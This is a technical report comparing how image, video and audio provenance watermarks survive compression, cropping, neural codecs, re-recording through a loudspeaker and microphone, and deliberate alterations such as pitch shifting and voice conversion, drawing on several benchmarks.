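| WavMark | 16 | MP3 128 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 100% |
| PixelSeal, default | 256 | H.264 CRF 23 | 0.984 | 0.949 | 4 of 6 clips |
| Video Seal, default | 256 | H.264 CRF 23 | 0.986 | 0.922 | 4 of 6 clips |
| PixelSeal, double strength | 256 | H.264 CRF 23 | 0.999 | 0.992 | 5 of 6 clips |
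| Video Seal, double strength | 256 | H.264 CRF 23 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 6 of 6 clips |

Eighteen of the 25 image configurations passed. DWT-DCT, an older method that doesn't use a neural network, did little better than chance. ChunkySeal failed because it has to fit 1,024 bits into the same picture. Its worst results came from a collection of small images (768 by 512 pixels), which have fewer pixels for each bit. Most of the other learned methods also did worst on that collection. Publishers who post thumbnails should therefore test the watermark at that size.

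For video, PixelSeal and Video Seal each failed at their default strength because of a single clip, a running crowd for PixelSeal and aspen trees for Video Seal. These failures matter less than they may seem to, because an accuracy of 0.922 means about 236 of 256 bits are correct, and the expected-payload test needs only 167. All six clips passed that test, but exact recovery, which a platform would need, failed on two.

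Doubling the strength solved the problem but reduced picture quality. On VMAF, a standard score of perceived video quality out of 100, PixelSeal dropped from 95.5 to 86.0 and Video Seal from 94.0 to 82.1. A much stronger setting was counterproductive. At 5.5 times its default strength, Video Seal scored 0.954 on average and 0.902 on its worst clip, probably because the codec damages such a strong pattern and the detector wasn't trained on one. An error-correcting code that could repair about 20 wrong bits seems a better remedy than more strength, although the identifier would have to be shorter.

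The computer used for decoding can also affect whether a payload is read exactly. Kazempourradi and colleagues decoded the same 13 marked files on two types of processor, and the results for two of the files differed by up to 2 of the 256 bits because the machines converted colours slightly differently before the detector ran. Both files used the very strong Video Seal setting, which had left some bits close to undecided.

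The audio results look better still. MP3 and AAC usually shift the sound by a fraction of a second, and the benchmark corrected for this by aligning each compressed recording with the original. A verifier with only the received copy cannot do that, but AudioSeal and WavMark did just as well when the team repeated the MP3 and AAC tests without alignment.

In an earlier benchmark, *A Comprehensive Real-World Assessment of Audio Watermarking Algorithms* (RAW-Bench), Özer, Choi and colleagues (2025) at Sony tested four audio watermarks. After MP3 compression, WavMark's bit accuracy was only 0.42 to 0.48 and SilentCipher's was 0.54 to 0.57, whereas both scored 1.000 in the October benchmark. A third test supports the newer result. In *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis*, Brulec, Karawade and Kinzinger (2026) compressed WavMark speech to 32 kilobits per second,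 half the lowest rate in RAW-Bench, and still recovered the whole payload from 86.9% of clips. RAW-Bench used more music and environmental sound, but found only small differences between those and speech. I suspect the low scores come from how RAW-Bench's software handled MP3 files, and I would not take them as evidence that MP3 removes these watermarks.

### Why cropping does more harm

Compression weakens a watermark but leaves each part of it in place. Cropping removes some parts and can also move the rest away from the positions the detector checks. Many detectors first resize the picture to a fixed size, so if someone crops it to the middle half of its width and height, the remaining part of the watermark appears at twice its usual scale. The detector then misreads bits even where the pattern is undamaged.

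In the October benchmark, cropping the picture to a quarter of its area reduced every TrustMark variant and Video Seal to chance. TrustMark fell to about 0.6 even when the crop kept 70% of each side. But all the configurations that passed the JPEG test also survived the other compression settings, shrinking, blur and changes in brightness.

PixelSeal's bit accuracy was 0.826 after the tighter crop, which would normally be enough for the expected-payload test but not for exact recovery. The Watermark Anything Model had the highest accuracy, 0.964. Its detector estimates whether each pixel is marked, so it doesn't need the whole frame, but its payload is only 32 bits.

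News clips are often cropped this way. Cropping a widescreen broadcast into a vertical video for phones keeps less than a third of the frame. A broadcaster that chose a watermark because it scored well on JPEG or H.264 compression could lose the identifier when its own social media team reformats the clip. Cropping doesn't affect the soundtrack, which is a good reason to watermark both the audio and the video.

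### Why a telephone line can erase an audio watermark

Traditional telephone systems sample sound 8,000 times a second. Sampling can represent only frequencies below half the sampling rate, so a call carries nothing above 4 kHz. People can still follow speech easily, since most of what they need is below that.

AudioSeal comes in a base model and a streaming model, and the October benchmark converted audio from each to 8 kHz sampling and back. The base model kept a bit accuracy of 0.999, while the streaming model fell to 0.505, which is chance. Kazempourradi and colleagues found a likely reason by subtracting the original sound from the marked sound. The base model puts most of its watermark energy below about 2 kHz, while the streaming model puts most of it between about 4 and 6 kHz, which the conversion removes.

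The two models scored within 0.001 of each other on the MP3 test, so that test does not reveal this problem. The streaming model at half strength also had better sound quality, so a radio station comparing only quality and MP3 results might choose it and then be unable to trace a clip played over a phone line. Detection would probably be worse for both models on a real call, because phone networks also compress speech with their own codecs, which were not tested.

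### Watermarks built for broadcasting

Broadcasters had their own watermark standards before the current interest in AI fakes. ATSC's *Audio Watermark Emission* (2016) specifies a watermark called VP1 for the American ATSC 3.0 system. VP1 uses the band from 2.5 to 5 kHz because it contains components that listeners notice and codecs therefore keep.

VP1 carries 106 symbols a second, each representing one bit. To read a bit, a detector takes the sound in that band, s, over an interval of 1/106 of a second and calculates

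R is the integral of s(u) · s(u − 3 ms) du over the first half of the interval, minus the same integral over the second half.

Each integral measures how closely the sound resembles itself 3 milliseconds earlier. If the resemblance is at least as strong in the first half as in the second, R is zero or positive and the bit is 1; otherwise, R is negative and the bit is 0. The embedder makes faint changes to the sound to give R the right sign. Changing the volume affects the size of R but not its sign. All the audio channels carry the same symbol at the same moment, so mixing surround sound down to stereo doesn't corrupt the message.

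The symbols form 159-bit blocks, each lasting 1.5 seconds. Each block has a fixed 32-bit header that marks its start, followed by a 127-bit packet. Simmons and Winograd's proposal uses only 50 bits of the packet, or about 33 bits a second, so much of it is presumably for detecting and correcting errors. That rate is slow, but 50 bits allow about a quadrillion identifiers. AudioSeal's 16 bits allow only 65,536, so a larger registry could not give each item its own code.

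Repetition also helps, because a 20-second clip contains at least 12 complete packets. If compression left each packet readable only 20% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of reading at least one would still be 93%.

The published ATSC standard contains little evidence on how well its audio watermark works in practice. ATSC reports acceptable results for typical uses from one implementation, but gives no error rates. The watermark may also work less well over telephone lines, where a 4 kHz limit would remove the top two-fifths of its frequency band.

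The companion video standard, ATSC's *Video Watermark Emission* (2026), puts data in the brightness of transmitted pixels. The data is intended to survive changes of bit rate, transcoding to another codec and delivery over HDMI, but the standard states that the watermark is not tamper-resistant and that an intermediary may deliberately obliterate it. A cable box often passes on only picture and sound, and the watermarks let a television recover the missing service information over the internet, which restores interactive applications and enhanced emergency alerts, according to CTA, the American consumer electronics association. The lack of tamper resistance is reasonable for that original purpose, because nobody in the chain has much reason to attack the watermark.

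The watermark can also be used to measure audiences. Verance's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* lists A/333, an ATSC standard for measuring viewership that televisions can activate through the watermark. Measuring viewership is easier than tracing a clip. A television tuned to one channel for ten minutes receives 400 audio packets, and the measurement company mainly needs to identify the channel. Someone tracing a 20-second clip has about a dozen packets and also needs the time of broadcast. Good results in audience measurement would therefore not prove that the watermark works on short clips.

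Some broadcast watermarks identify the advert, film or programme instead of the channel. A standard from SMPTE (2020), a professional society for film and television engineers, gives examples that carry registered identifiers, such as Ad-ID for adverts and EIDR for films and programmes. Such a code would still identify the programme when another channel repeats it.

Broadcasters can also remove a watermark. ATSC has published guidance, *Audio Watermark Modification and Erasure* (2026), for stations that reuse content another broadcaster has already marked. Erasing the old code prevents televisions from responding to the wrong station, but a report made from another channel's footage may then point only to the station that aired it last, much as when newsrooms replace a camera's credential with their own. ATSC also makes both the audio and the video watermark optional, so a platform can't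 assume that a broadcast ever had one.

### Neural codecs are much harder to survive

MP3 keeps a rounded version of the original sound. In a neural codec, one network converts the sound into a short series of codes from a learned list, and a second network generates new sound from those codes. The result can sound very close to the original even though its waveform is different. Some of these codecs need only about 1 kilobit per second, less than a hundredth of the MP3 rate in the October benchmark's pass test.

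Television channels normally use conventional codecs, so the news clip would not usually pass through a neural codec on its way to a viewer. But Brulec and colleagues point out that current systems for generating audio are built on neural codecs, so someone who later uses AI to alter the voice in the clip may well run it through one. An attacker could also use a neural codec just to remove the watermark.

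RAW-Bench tested four audio watermarks against 20 distortions and found that two neural codecs, EnCodec and DAC, did the most damage. After EnCodec, AudioSeal had a bit accuracy of 0.96 and yielded the full payload 65% of the time. Bit accuracy was 0.64 for Timbre, 0.33 for SilentCipher and zero for WavMark, and none of the three ever yielded a full payload. Random guesses would score about 0.5, so RAW-Bench evidently counts all the bits as wrong when a detector finds no message. After DAC, no method recovered a full payload.

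Özer and colleagues also retrained AudioSeal and SilentCipher on the full set of distortions, including both codecs. AudioSeal's rate of exact payload recovery after EnCodec rose to 79%, but neither method recovered any payloads after DAC. The researchers argue that watermarking and compression conflict because a watermark adds information people can't hear and a codec is designed to remove it, so a perfect codec would remove every imperceptible watermark.

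That argument is right about the limit, but real codecs still fall short of it. Brulec and colleagues tested a recent version of AudioSeal on short speech clips, using the same DAC settings as RAW-Bench. They recovered the full payload from between 48% and 90% of the clips, whereas RAW-Bench had recovered it from none. The newer software and the speech-only material may explain some of the difference. WavMark failed completely after DAC in both tests.

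Several groups have responded by putting the watermark into what a codec preserves. *LATENT-MARK*, by Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026) at National Taiwan University, describes one method. A codec's encoder represents each short stretch of sound as a list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with many dimensions. Latent-Mark picks a secret direction in that space and makes small changes to the waveform over 150 rounds, so that the points move in that direction on average. The codec largely keeps this shift because it encodes the shift as part of the sound. A detector runs the encoder again and measures how far the points lie along the secret direction.

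They then used a neural codec called SNAC to compress marked clips from eight collections of speech, music and environmental sound. Between 58% and 93% of the Latent-Mark clips remained detectable, depending on the collection. In any collection, at most 8.3% of the AudioSeal clips and 4.2% of the WavMark clips remained detectable, and none of the SilentCipher clips did.

These results have limited use for provenance. Latent-Mark carries no payload, so it can show that a clip is marked but can't link it to a credential. Chen and colleagues also set a lenient threshold, 1.5 standard deviations above the average score of unmarked audio. If those scores follow a normal distribution, about 7% of unmarked clips would exceed it, and the main version reported a watermark in up to 9.2% of unmarked clips. A platform that checks millions of uploads could not use a detector with that error rate. The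 main test also favours the method, because the method adjusted the watermark to survive the same codec used in the test.

Performance on unfamiliar codecs matters more, since nobody can know which codec a clip will pass through. In *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking*, Juvela (2026) trained identical models through different neural codecs and tested each on 1,000 speech recordings. The table shows the percentage of marked recordings detected when the detector also flags 1% of unmarked ones, so a detector that guessed at random would score about 1%. None of the models was trained on NanoCodec.

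| Training codec | No compression | EnCodec, 6 kbps | DAC | NanoCodec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnCodec | 21.0 | 99.7 | 6.8 | 1.9 |
| Mimi | 92.1 | 98.1 | 95.6 | 73.7 |
| SNAC | 89.3 | 88.9 | 86.7 | 70.9 |
| Mimi and SNAC | 96.8 | 97.9 | 98.0 | 77.2 |
| AudioSeal, for comparison | 100.0 | 62.7 | 100.0 | 0.9 |

The model trained only through EnCodec specialised so much that it missed most watermarks in uncompressed audio. Training through Mimi and SNAC gave much broader protection. Both codecs run at about 1 kilobit per second, and Juvela suggests that such a low bitrate forces the watermark into more essential parts of the sound. Still, the model trained on both missed the watermark in almost a quarter of recordings after NanoCodec. It was also weaker than AudioSeal against ordinary compression. After MP3 at 32 kilobits per second, it detected 87.2% of watermarks, while AudioSeal detected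 all of them. The watermarks from these models also carry no payload. The test compared marked and unmarked recordings that had been through the same codec, so a detector with one fixed threshold for every kind of audio might do worse.

Other recent systems do carry an identifier. *NeuMark* (2026) spreads a 16-bit message across the layers of codes in a neural speech codec. *Investigating Codec-Internal Latent Audio Watermarking for Neural Codec Robustness* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) embeds 32 bits before a codec-like network generates the sound. Both papers describe trade-offs, and neither claims to have solved the problem.

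### Several codecs in a row

Most tests apply one codec, but a broadcast clip goes through several. Brulec and colleagues measured the effect of repeated compression by running speech through EnCodec up to four times at 24 kilobits per second. They compared AudioSeal with their own method, DeltaMark, which adds a 16-bit payload to EnCodec's internal representation.

| EnCodec passes | DeltaMark detected | DeltaMark exact recovery | AudioSeal detected | AudioSeal exact recovery |
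|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 84.0% | 100.0% | 65.0% |
| 2 | 98.5% | 60.6% | 88.4% | 20.4% |
| 3 | 94.9% | 40.4% | 39.3% | 4.0% |
| 4 | 89.3% | 24.6% | 11.2% | 0.6% |

AudioSeal and DeltaMark payloads survive four passes far less often than they would if each pass had the same independent chance of destroying them. In that case, AudioSeal's 65% survival rate after one pass would fall to 18% after four, and DeltaMark's 84% would fall to 50%. Damage seems to accumulate, so a bit that barely survives one pass is more likely to fail on the next.

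DeltaMark's advantage doesn't depend on training with the codec. The watermark from a version trained without EnCodec compression was still detectable 87.0% of the time after four passes, although exact recovery was only 4.4%. DeltaMark also reduces sound quality. On PESQ, a speech quality score with a maximum of about 4.6, it scored 3.32, compared with 4.48 for AudioSeal, mostly because it has to pass the original audio through EnCodec's networks to add the watermark. DeltaMark's watermark was detectable only 6.9% of the time after compression with another codec, TiCodec.

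Mixing codecs lowers detection even further. Juvela put recordings through neural codecs in random order. The model trained on Mimi and SNAC detected 50.9% of them after two codecs and 21.9% after three, while AudioSeal detected 7.2% and 1.8%.

A chain of conventional codecs is probably gentler. If one encoder rounds a value to 36 using steps of 12, a second encoder with the same step size leaves it at 36. But a step of 10 would move it to 40, and resizing the picture between encoders changes all the values before the next one rounds them. The October benchmark's video scores don't include this accumulated damage, because the team compressed each marked clip only once, from a lossless copy. The failures at default strength after a single encoding are therefore a reason to use a stronger setting or error correction, and to test the watermark on the whole chain.

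## Do audio watermarks survive re-recording with a microphone?

Most of the audio watermarks that researchers have played through a real loudspeaker fail when the microphone is half a metre away, including some that survive MP3 compression almost undamaged. DeAR, which was trained on room echo, still had over 92% of its bits correct at one metre. At 2.5 metres, a more realistic distance for someone who might film a television, only one of nine openly available methods kept more than 80% of its bits, and that method carries only ten bits.

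### What happens between a loudspeaker and a microphone

A loudspeaker turns digital samples into air pressure, the room adds echoes, and the microphone samples the result using a clock of its own. One formula describes most of this:

y(t) = Σ h(k) · x(t − k) + n(t), summed over every delay k.

Here x is the sound the television plays, y is the recording and n is background noise. The impulse response h is what the microphone would pick up if the loudspeaker produced a single sharp click. It starts with the direct sound, followed by separate reflections from walls and furniture, then a dense tail that can last several tenths of a second. The sum, called a convolution, adds up many copies of the original sound, each with its own delay and loudness.

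Echo harms watermarks that depend on fine timing. An echo that arrives half a cycle late partly cancels a tone, and one that arrives a whole cycle late reinforces it. A room therefore strengthens some frequencies and nearly removes others, and the pattern changes whenever the phone moves. Echoes also make earlier bits overlap later ones. VP1, the ATSC broadcast watermark, sends 106 symbols a second, so an echo lasting 0.4 seconds overlaps the next 42 symbols.

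VP1's design gives some protection against reflections. Its detector measures how closely the sound resembles itself 3 milliseconds earlier, and a reflection that travels an extra metre arrives about 3 milliseconds late, which increases the resemblance. But the increase is about the same in both halves of a symbol, and the detector subtracts one half's measurement from the other's, so most of the effect should cancel.

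Small loudspeakers produce little bass, and voice-recording software often cuts the highest and lowest frequencies. A watermark in a missing frequency band disappears, as the streaming AudioSeal watermark did when the October 2026 benchmark converted the audio to telephone-quality sampling.

Distance matters because each doubling of it makes the direct sound about 6 decibels weaker, while background noise and the echo tail stay roughly the same. Moving a phone from 0.5 to 2.5 metres away weakens the direct sound by 14 decibels, and moving it to 5 metres weakens it by 20, which leaves one hundredth of the power. Speech is usually still easy to follow, but a watermark starts from a much lower level. Kazempourradi and colleagues measured AudioSeal's base watermark at 27 decibels below the sound that carries it and WavMark's at 36 decibels below, or about 1/540 and 1/4,300 of its power. In a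 room where the noise is 25 decibels below the speech, both watermarks are weaker than the noise, and a detector can find them only by combining many samples.

Automatic gain control turns quiet passages up and loud ones down, which can corrupt a watermark that represents a bit as a small difference in loudness between neighbouring moments. Noise suppression is probably more harmful, since it removes sound that is faint and noise-like, as many watermarks are. Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Aligned Speech Watermarking for Robustness to Reconstruction Distortions*, report that watermarks designed to be faint do badly when speech reconstruction models suppress them. They propose a watermark that resembles speech and is concentrated where someone is talking, so that it can be stronger and still hard to notice.

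Each device's clock also runs slightly fast or slow. If the two clocks differ by 50 parts per million, the recording drifts by a quarter of a millisecond in five seconds. That is half a cycle at 2 kHz, so a detector that compares the recording with a fixed 2 kHz pattern would by then measure the opposite of what it should.

A detector that loses synchronisation can fail to read a watermark that is still intact. For example, if a watermark stores 16 bits in consecutive time slots and the detector starts one slot late, it compares each bit with its neighbour, and only about half of them match. A timing error can therefore reduce the match rate to chance at once, whereas noise usually lowers it gradually.

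Designers have several ways to prevent this. VP1 repeats a fixed header every 1.5 seconds, WavMark's detector searches for a synchronisation pattern, and AudioSeal's detector works frame by frame. Short blocks also limit clock drift, which in the example above would be only 0.05 milliseconds over one second.

### How DeAR imitates re-recording

*DeAR* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) presented the first deep-learning watermark built to survive re-recording. It was intended to help trace leaks. An employee could play a confidential recording aloud and capture it on another device, which would preserve the words but might destroy a watermark that identifies the leaker.

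Like other recent watermarks, DeAR has an encoder and a decoder that its developers trained together. The distortion layer between them imitates a loudspeaker, a room and a microphone. During training, audio passes through the system as follows:

1. A wavelet transform splits the audio into a lower and an upper frequency band. At the 44.1 kHz sampling rate the team used, the boundary is at about 11 kHz.
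2. The encoder, a neural network, takes the lower band and a 100-bit payload and calculates a small change. The system multiplies the change by a strength factor, normally 1, and adds it to the lower band.
3. An inverse transform joins the two bands into marked audio.
4. The distortion layer convolves the marked audio with a randomly chosen room impulse response, removes frequencies outside 1 to 4 kHz, and adds random noise 20 to 25 decibels below the signal.
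5. The decoder, another neural network, takes the lower band of the distorted audio and estimates all 100 bits.

The impulse responses came from a Bell Labs chamber with adjustable acoustics. The distortion layer consists of formulas so that gradients can pass through it during training, which is also why some developers replace a codec with a smooth approximation.

Training minimises the total

L = 150 Lₑ + L_w + 0.01 L_d.

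Lₑ is the mean squared difference between the marked and original lower bands, and L_w is the mean squared error in the decoded bits, which the system represents as −1 and +1. L_d comes from a third network that classifies audio as marked or unmarked, and it falls as the watermark becomes harder for that network to detect. The encoder must therefore make changes that are small and hard to detect but can still be decoded after the audio passes through the simulated room.

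Liu and colleagues trained DeAR on 12,000 pieces of music and tested it on 200 others, each about 11 seconds long. They played the marked music through a Sennheiser loudspeaker and recorded it with a USB microphone, both consumer models. The table shows the percentage of bits the decoder read correctly. For the version with extra training, the team added other distortions, such as MP3 compression and resampling, to the distortion layer. The last column shows results for a 2018 method by Liu, Huang and Huang, which treats re-recording simply as added noise.

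| Distance | DeAR | DeAR, extra training | Liu, Huang and Huang |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 99.2 | 98.7 | 77.1 |
| 20 cm | 98.6 | 98.5 | 82.6 |
| 50 cm | 93.4 | 95.0 | 74.8 |
| 1 m | 92.7 | 91.3 | 66.0 |

The team then retrained DeAR several times, removing one part of the distortion layer each time. Without echo, accuracy fell from 99.2% to 73.6%, and without noise it fell to 75.8%. Removing the frequency filter hardly affected recordings from the USB microphone, but it reduced accuracy from 98.6% to 92.6% on an iPhone 12 Pro. Training with simulated echo evidently helps a watermark survive real echo, and a method trained without it may fail when audio is re-recorded in a room, even if it handles codecs well.

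DeAR's watermark is also fairly strong, at about 26 decibels below the music. Halving its strength reduced accuracy from 99.2% to 94.8%, and cutting the strength to a fifth reduced accuracy to 79.6%.

If bit errors are independent, an average accuracy of 98.6% at 20 centimetres means all 100 bits would be right in only 23% of recordings. At one metre, all 100 would be right in about one in 2,000. A standard error-correcting code that repairs up to ten errors would use 63 of the 100 bits, leaving 37, which is enough for more than 100 billion identifiers. Under the same assumption, it would recover the identifier from nearly nine in ten recordings at one metre.

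The alignment method is a more serious problem. For each recording, Liu and colleagues tried time shifts across a range of 5,000 samples, compared the decoded bits with the true payload, and kept the best score. A newsroom checking for its own watermark could do the same, but each extra shift increases the chance of an accidental match. With 5,000 independent tries, the newsroom would need to set its threshold at 81 matching bits instead of 74 to keep the overall chance of a false match below one in a million. DeAR's average at one metre would still pass comfortably. A platform that doesn't know the payload can't pick the best shift this way, so it would need a synchronisation signal or a code for checking whether the decoded bits form a valid message.

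The team embedded the same 100 bits in every test file and reported no results for unmarked recordings, so the test doesn't establish a false-match rate. It also used only music and covered distances only up to one metre.

Later benchmarks have not settled how well DeAR works elsewhere. RAW-Bench and the October 2026 benchmark did not include it. *SoK* (Wen, Innuganti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed DeAR alongside 21 other schemes but did not test it. The weakness it lists for DeAR is that its developers did not train it against loss of synchronisation.

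### Nine watermarks in a real room

"SoK" stands for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey common in computer security. Wen and colleagues reproduced nine watermarking schemes with public source code and tested them against 22 kinds of distortion in 109 configurations, using more than 200,000 watermarked recordings. An earlier benchmark, AudioMarkBench, covered three schemes and 15 kinds of distortion, on speech only.

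The physical test was much smaller, using five marked samples per scheme. The team played them through a MacBook Pro's built-in loudspeaker and recorded them with a MacBook Pro's built-in microphone at 0.5, 2.5 and 5 metres. At 0.5 metres they also tried a HyperX USB microphone and a Logitech loudspeaker. A scheme passed if its bit accuracy stayed above 0.8.

| Scheme | 0.5 m, laptop | 0.5 m, USB microphone | 0.5 m, separate loudspeaker | 2.5 m, laptop | 5 m, laptop |
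|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timbre | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| WavMark | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Patchwork | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| AudioSeal, SilentCipher, audiowmark, RobustDNN, Norm-space, FSVC | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Patchwork's only pass is doubtful. The study's summary table lists it, but according to the text, the bits recovered at 0.5 metres were nearly random for every scheme except WavMark and Timbre.

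A scheme that barely passed, with a bit accuracy of 0.8, would recover a complete 16-bit payload less than 3% of the time and a complete 10-bit payload about 11% of the time if its errors were independent. Both payloads are too short for the expected-payload test.

Four of the schemes have detectors that report whether a watermark is present, separately from reading its bits. WavMark's detector scored 100% at 0.5 metres with all three sets of equipment and 0% at 2.5 metres. AudioSeal's never scored above 4.4%. SilentCipher's scored between 0 and 30% at 0.5 metres, depending on the equipment. Each scheme was tested on only five samples, so figures such as 4.4% must be averages of a finer score and don't show what share of recordings a detector would catch. The team checked for false detections only on clean digital files. Re-recorded audio without a watermark would be a more relevant control,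 because room noise might resemble a watermark.

Synchronisation is a better explanation than strength for why WavMark survived at 0.5 metres and AudioSeal did not. In the October 2026 benchmark, AudioSeal's watermark had about eight times the power of WavMark's. WavMark, Timbre and Patchwork were also the only schemes to withstand a change in the recording's duration, which Wen and colleagues attribute to the way these schemes repeat the watermark throughout the audio. A detector that misreads one repetition, or loses its place, can use another. With only nine schemes, the match might be a coincidence, but it is consistent with the effects of clock drift and an unknown starting point.

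The team also tested all nine schemes in software by applying room impulse responses. The results matched the physical test at 0.5 metres for seven schemes. Audiowmark passed in software but failed in the room, and Patchwork did the reverse. WavMark also passed in software but failed completely at 2.5 metres. Simulating echo alone can identify many weak schemes, but it can't show that a watermark will work across a living room.

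Wen and colleagues suggest that equipment makes little difference, although they point out that most schemes had already failed on the laptop, so their accuracy could not fall much further. WavMark and Timbre, however, passed with every combination of equipment, which is encouraging for news clips that could be played on any television and recorded on any phone.

Timbre's result at 2.5 metres is the most relevant to someone filming a television, but Timbre would make a poor broadcast watermark. Its ten bits allow only 1,024 identifiers. Its bit accuracy was about 65% on undamaged recordings of singing, so music in a programme could be a problem. *Self Voice Conversion as an Attack against Neural Audio Watermarking* (Özer, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in benchmarks, Timbre's robustness comes with a more noticeable watermark.

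These results probably understate how well a watermark designed to survive re-recording could do. The survey lists DeAR and AudioQR as trained with room impulse responses, but neither was among the nine schemes tested. The team also left out proprietary systems such as Google's SynthID because it tested only schemes with public code.

### AudioSeal in the October 2026 benchmark

The October 2026 benchmark included re-recording only as a simulation. In a separate experiment on combining watermarks and fingerprints, Kazempourradi and colleagues used AudioSeal's base model to watermark a set of registered tracks. They then altered the marked copies in 20 ways, including the simulated re-recording, telephone filtering, loud background music, reverberation and small changes in pitch or speed.

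AudioSeal's full 16-bit identifier was readable in 24% of the altered copies, compared with 98% in the benchmark's test of routine compression, resampling, volume changes and noise. The 24% averages all the alterations, so it isn't a survival rate for re-recording. The watermark added useful coverage beyond a fingerprint only for telephone filtering and loud background music, so it added little after the simulated re-recording, which is consistent with its failure in the physical test.

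This experiment had better false-match controls than either physical test. The team altered recordings of 400 unmarked tracks in the same ways and ran AudioSeal's detector on all 8,400 files. The detector reported a watermark in one file, and the identifier it read matched none of the 199 in the registry. Poor recovery therefore seems to be a much larger problem for AudioSeal than false matches, at least with a registry that small. A random 16-bit reading would match one of 199 identifiers about 0.3% of the time, and more often with a larger registry.

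### Cinavia and the cost of surviving a cinema

Cinavia is a film soundtrack watermark designed to survive re-recording with a microphone. Verance, the broadcast watermark company, began developing it in 1999 to identify films recorded in a cinema with a camcorder. From 2012, every new consumer Blu-ray player had to include a Cinavia detector.

Studios put one version of the mark in cinema soundtracks. A home player that detected it stopped and displayed a message, because the film must have come from a cinema. Another version was for commercial discs, which should also contain a valid key for AACS, the Blu-ray encryption system. If the player found this version without the key, it treated the disc as a copy and muted the sound.

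Cinavia makes small changes to the phase, or timing, of tones within the range people hear best, which both loudspeakers and codecs have to preserve. It uses heavy error correction and marks only passages where the soundtrack is loud enough to hide the changes. The detector therefore has to combine weak evidence over a stretch of audio to determine whether the watermark is present.

Cinavia's payload is tiny, at three bits every 15 seconds, or 0.2 bits a second. That is enough to indicate which rule a player should apply, but a 50-bit identifier of the kind Simmons and Winograd proposed for broadcasts would take more than four minutes to deliver. A 20-second news clip would carry only three bits, because it contains one complete 15-second window.

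| Watermark | Payload rate | Time to send 50 bits |
|---|---|---|
| VP1, as Simmons and Winograd propose to use it | 33 bits per second | 1.5 seconds |
| DeAR | 9 bits per second | 5.7 seconds |
| Cinavia | 0.2 bits per second | 250 seconds |

This lets Cinavia use five seconds of sound for each bit, whereas VP1 uses 0.03 seconds. If the two watermarks were equally strong, the longer time would give Cinavia an advantage of about 22 decibels, slightly more than the 20 decibels lost when a microphone moves from 0.5 to 5 metres away. A film also lasts long enough for hundreds of detection attempts. The designers could let detection take longer, and they had good reason to, because a false detection would interrupt a paying customer's film.

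Verance says that Cinavia survives recording through a microphone and that its design goals included surviving speed changes of up to 10% and mixing surround sound down to one channel, but it gives no error rates with these claims. In 2013 several software companies sold or tested ways to prevent players from showing Cinavia's messages, and one released a program that cut the marked passages out of the soundtrack, leaving audible gaps. This suggests that players detected the mark often enough to bother users. But many people using these products were playing copied discs, so this is weak evidence about recordings made in cinemas.

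A provenance watermark could use an approach similar to Cinavia's to show only that audio came from a registered channel, though it couldn't copy Cinavia directly. A broadcaster could send that information in a few bits, which a detector might recover across a room, and send the full identifier in a second watermark with a higher data rate, for better-quality copies.

### Comparing the tests

| Source | Method | Type of test | Distance | Payload | False-match control | Result |
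|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | DeAR | Physical | 5 cm to 1 m | 100 bits in 11 seconds | None reported | 99.2% of bits correct at 5 cm, 92.7% at 1 m |
| Wen and colleagues | Timbre | Physical | 0.5 to 5 m | 10 bits | Clean digital files | Over 80% of bits correct up to 2.5 m |
| Wen and colleagues | WavMark | Physical | 0.5 to 5 m | 16 bits | Clean digital files | Over 80% of bits correct at 0.5 m only |
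| Wen and colleagues | AudioSeal | Physical | 0.5 to 5 m | 16 bits | Clean digital files | Failed at every distance |
| Kazempourradi and colleagues | AudioSeal | Simulated | Not applicable | 16 bits | 8,400 altered unmarked files | 24% exact recovery over all 20 alterations |
| Verance | Cinavia | Company statement | Cinema | 3 bits in 15 seconds | No figure | Said to survive a microphone |

DeAR and WavMark both worked at half a metre. The table can't show which is better, because DeAR carried about six times as many bits and WavMark's detector had to find its own position in the recording. A fair comparison would require playing audio marked by each through the same loudspeaker, at distances up to several metres, and testing unmarked recordings too.

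### What deliberate alteration does

Someone who wants to remove the watermark can damage it much more than a person who only wants to record a copy of the programme on a phone, and can do so without making the speech hard to follow.

Changing the pitch is one of the simplest ways to defeat a watermark. It shifts every frequency in the recording, so the watermark is no longer at the frequencies the detector checks. Wen and colleagues found that pitch changes reduced bit accuracy below 0.6 for all nine schemes, while the audio still scored above 4 out of 5 on an automatic measure of quality. In the October 2026 benchmark, AudioSeal's identifier also failed to survive changes in pitch, tempo or speed.

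Audio can change speed without anyone trying to remove the watermark. European broadcasters have traditionally run cinema films about 4% fast to fit their frame rate, and people speed up clips before posting them. This may be why Verance designed its Cinavia watermark to tolerate speed changes. A broadcaster choosing a watermark should test it against these changes as well as codecs.

Voice conversion, normally used to make one person sound like another, is harder for watermarks to survive. The software analyses a recording into the words, the character of the voice and sometimes the melody of the speech, then generates new audio from that description. The description doesn't include the watermark, so nothing should carry it into the new audio. All five voice conversion systems that Wen and colleagues tried reduced the watermarks they tested to about 50% bit accuracy.

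Özer, Ge and colleagues ran each recording through voice conversion with the original speaker as the target. The speaker and words stay the same, and a listener may notice nothing wrong. They tested four neural watermarks (AudioSeal, Timbre, and the newer WMCodec and VoiceMark) and an older method that doesn't use a neural network. Before the conversion, the four neural watermarks had bit accuracies of at least 98.5%. Afterwards, all five methods had bit accuracies between 46% and 51%.

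Conversion degraded the speech only slightly. A speech recogniser got 11.4% of words wrong in the originals and 11.5% or 12.0% after conversion, depending on the system. Automatic quality scores stayed close to the originals, but a measure of speaker similarity fell from 1 to 0.86 or 0.75, so a careful listener who knows the speaker might notice a difference.

VoiceMark and Timbre both remained readable when Özer and colleagues used software to rebuild the waveform without converting the voice. Neither survived voice conversion, even though VoiceMark's developers built it to survive voice cloning. Similarly, a watermark trained through one neural codec often failed on another.

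Wen and colleagues also found that text-to-speech systems trained on recordings marked with Timbre reproduced the watermark along with the voice, with nearly all its bits correct in newly generated sentences. This could help a broadcaster prove that somebody had cloned a presenter's voice from its programmes. It could also mislead a platform that didn't compare the clip with the original programme, because a sentence the presenter never spoke would carry the broadcaster's genuine identifier.

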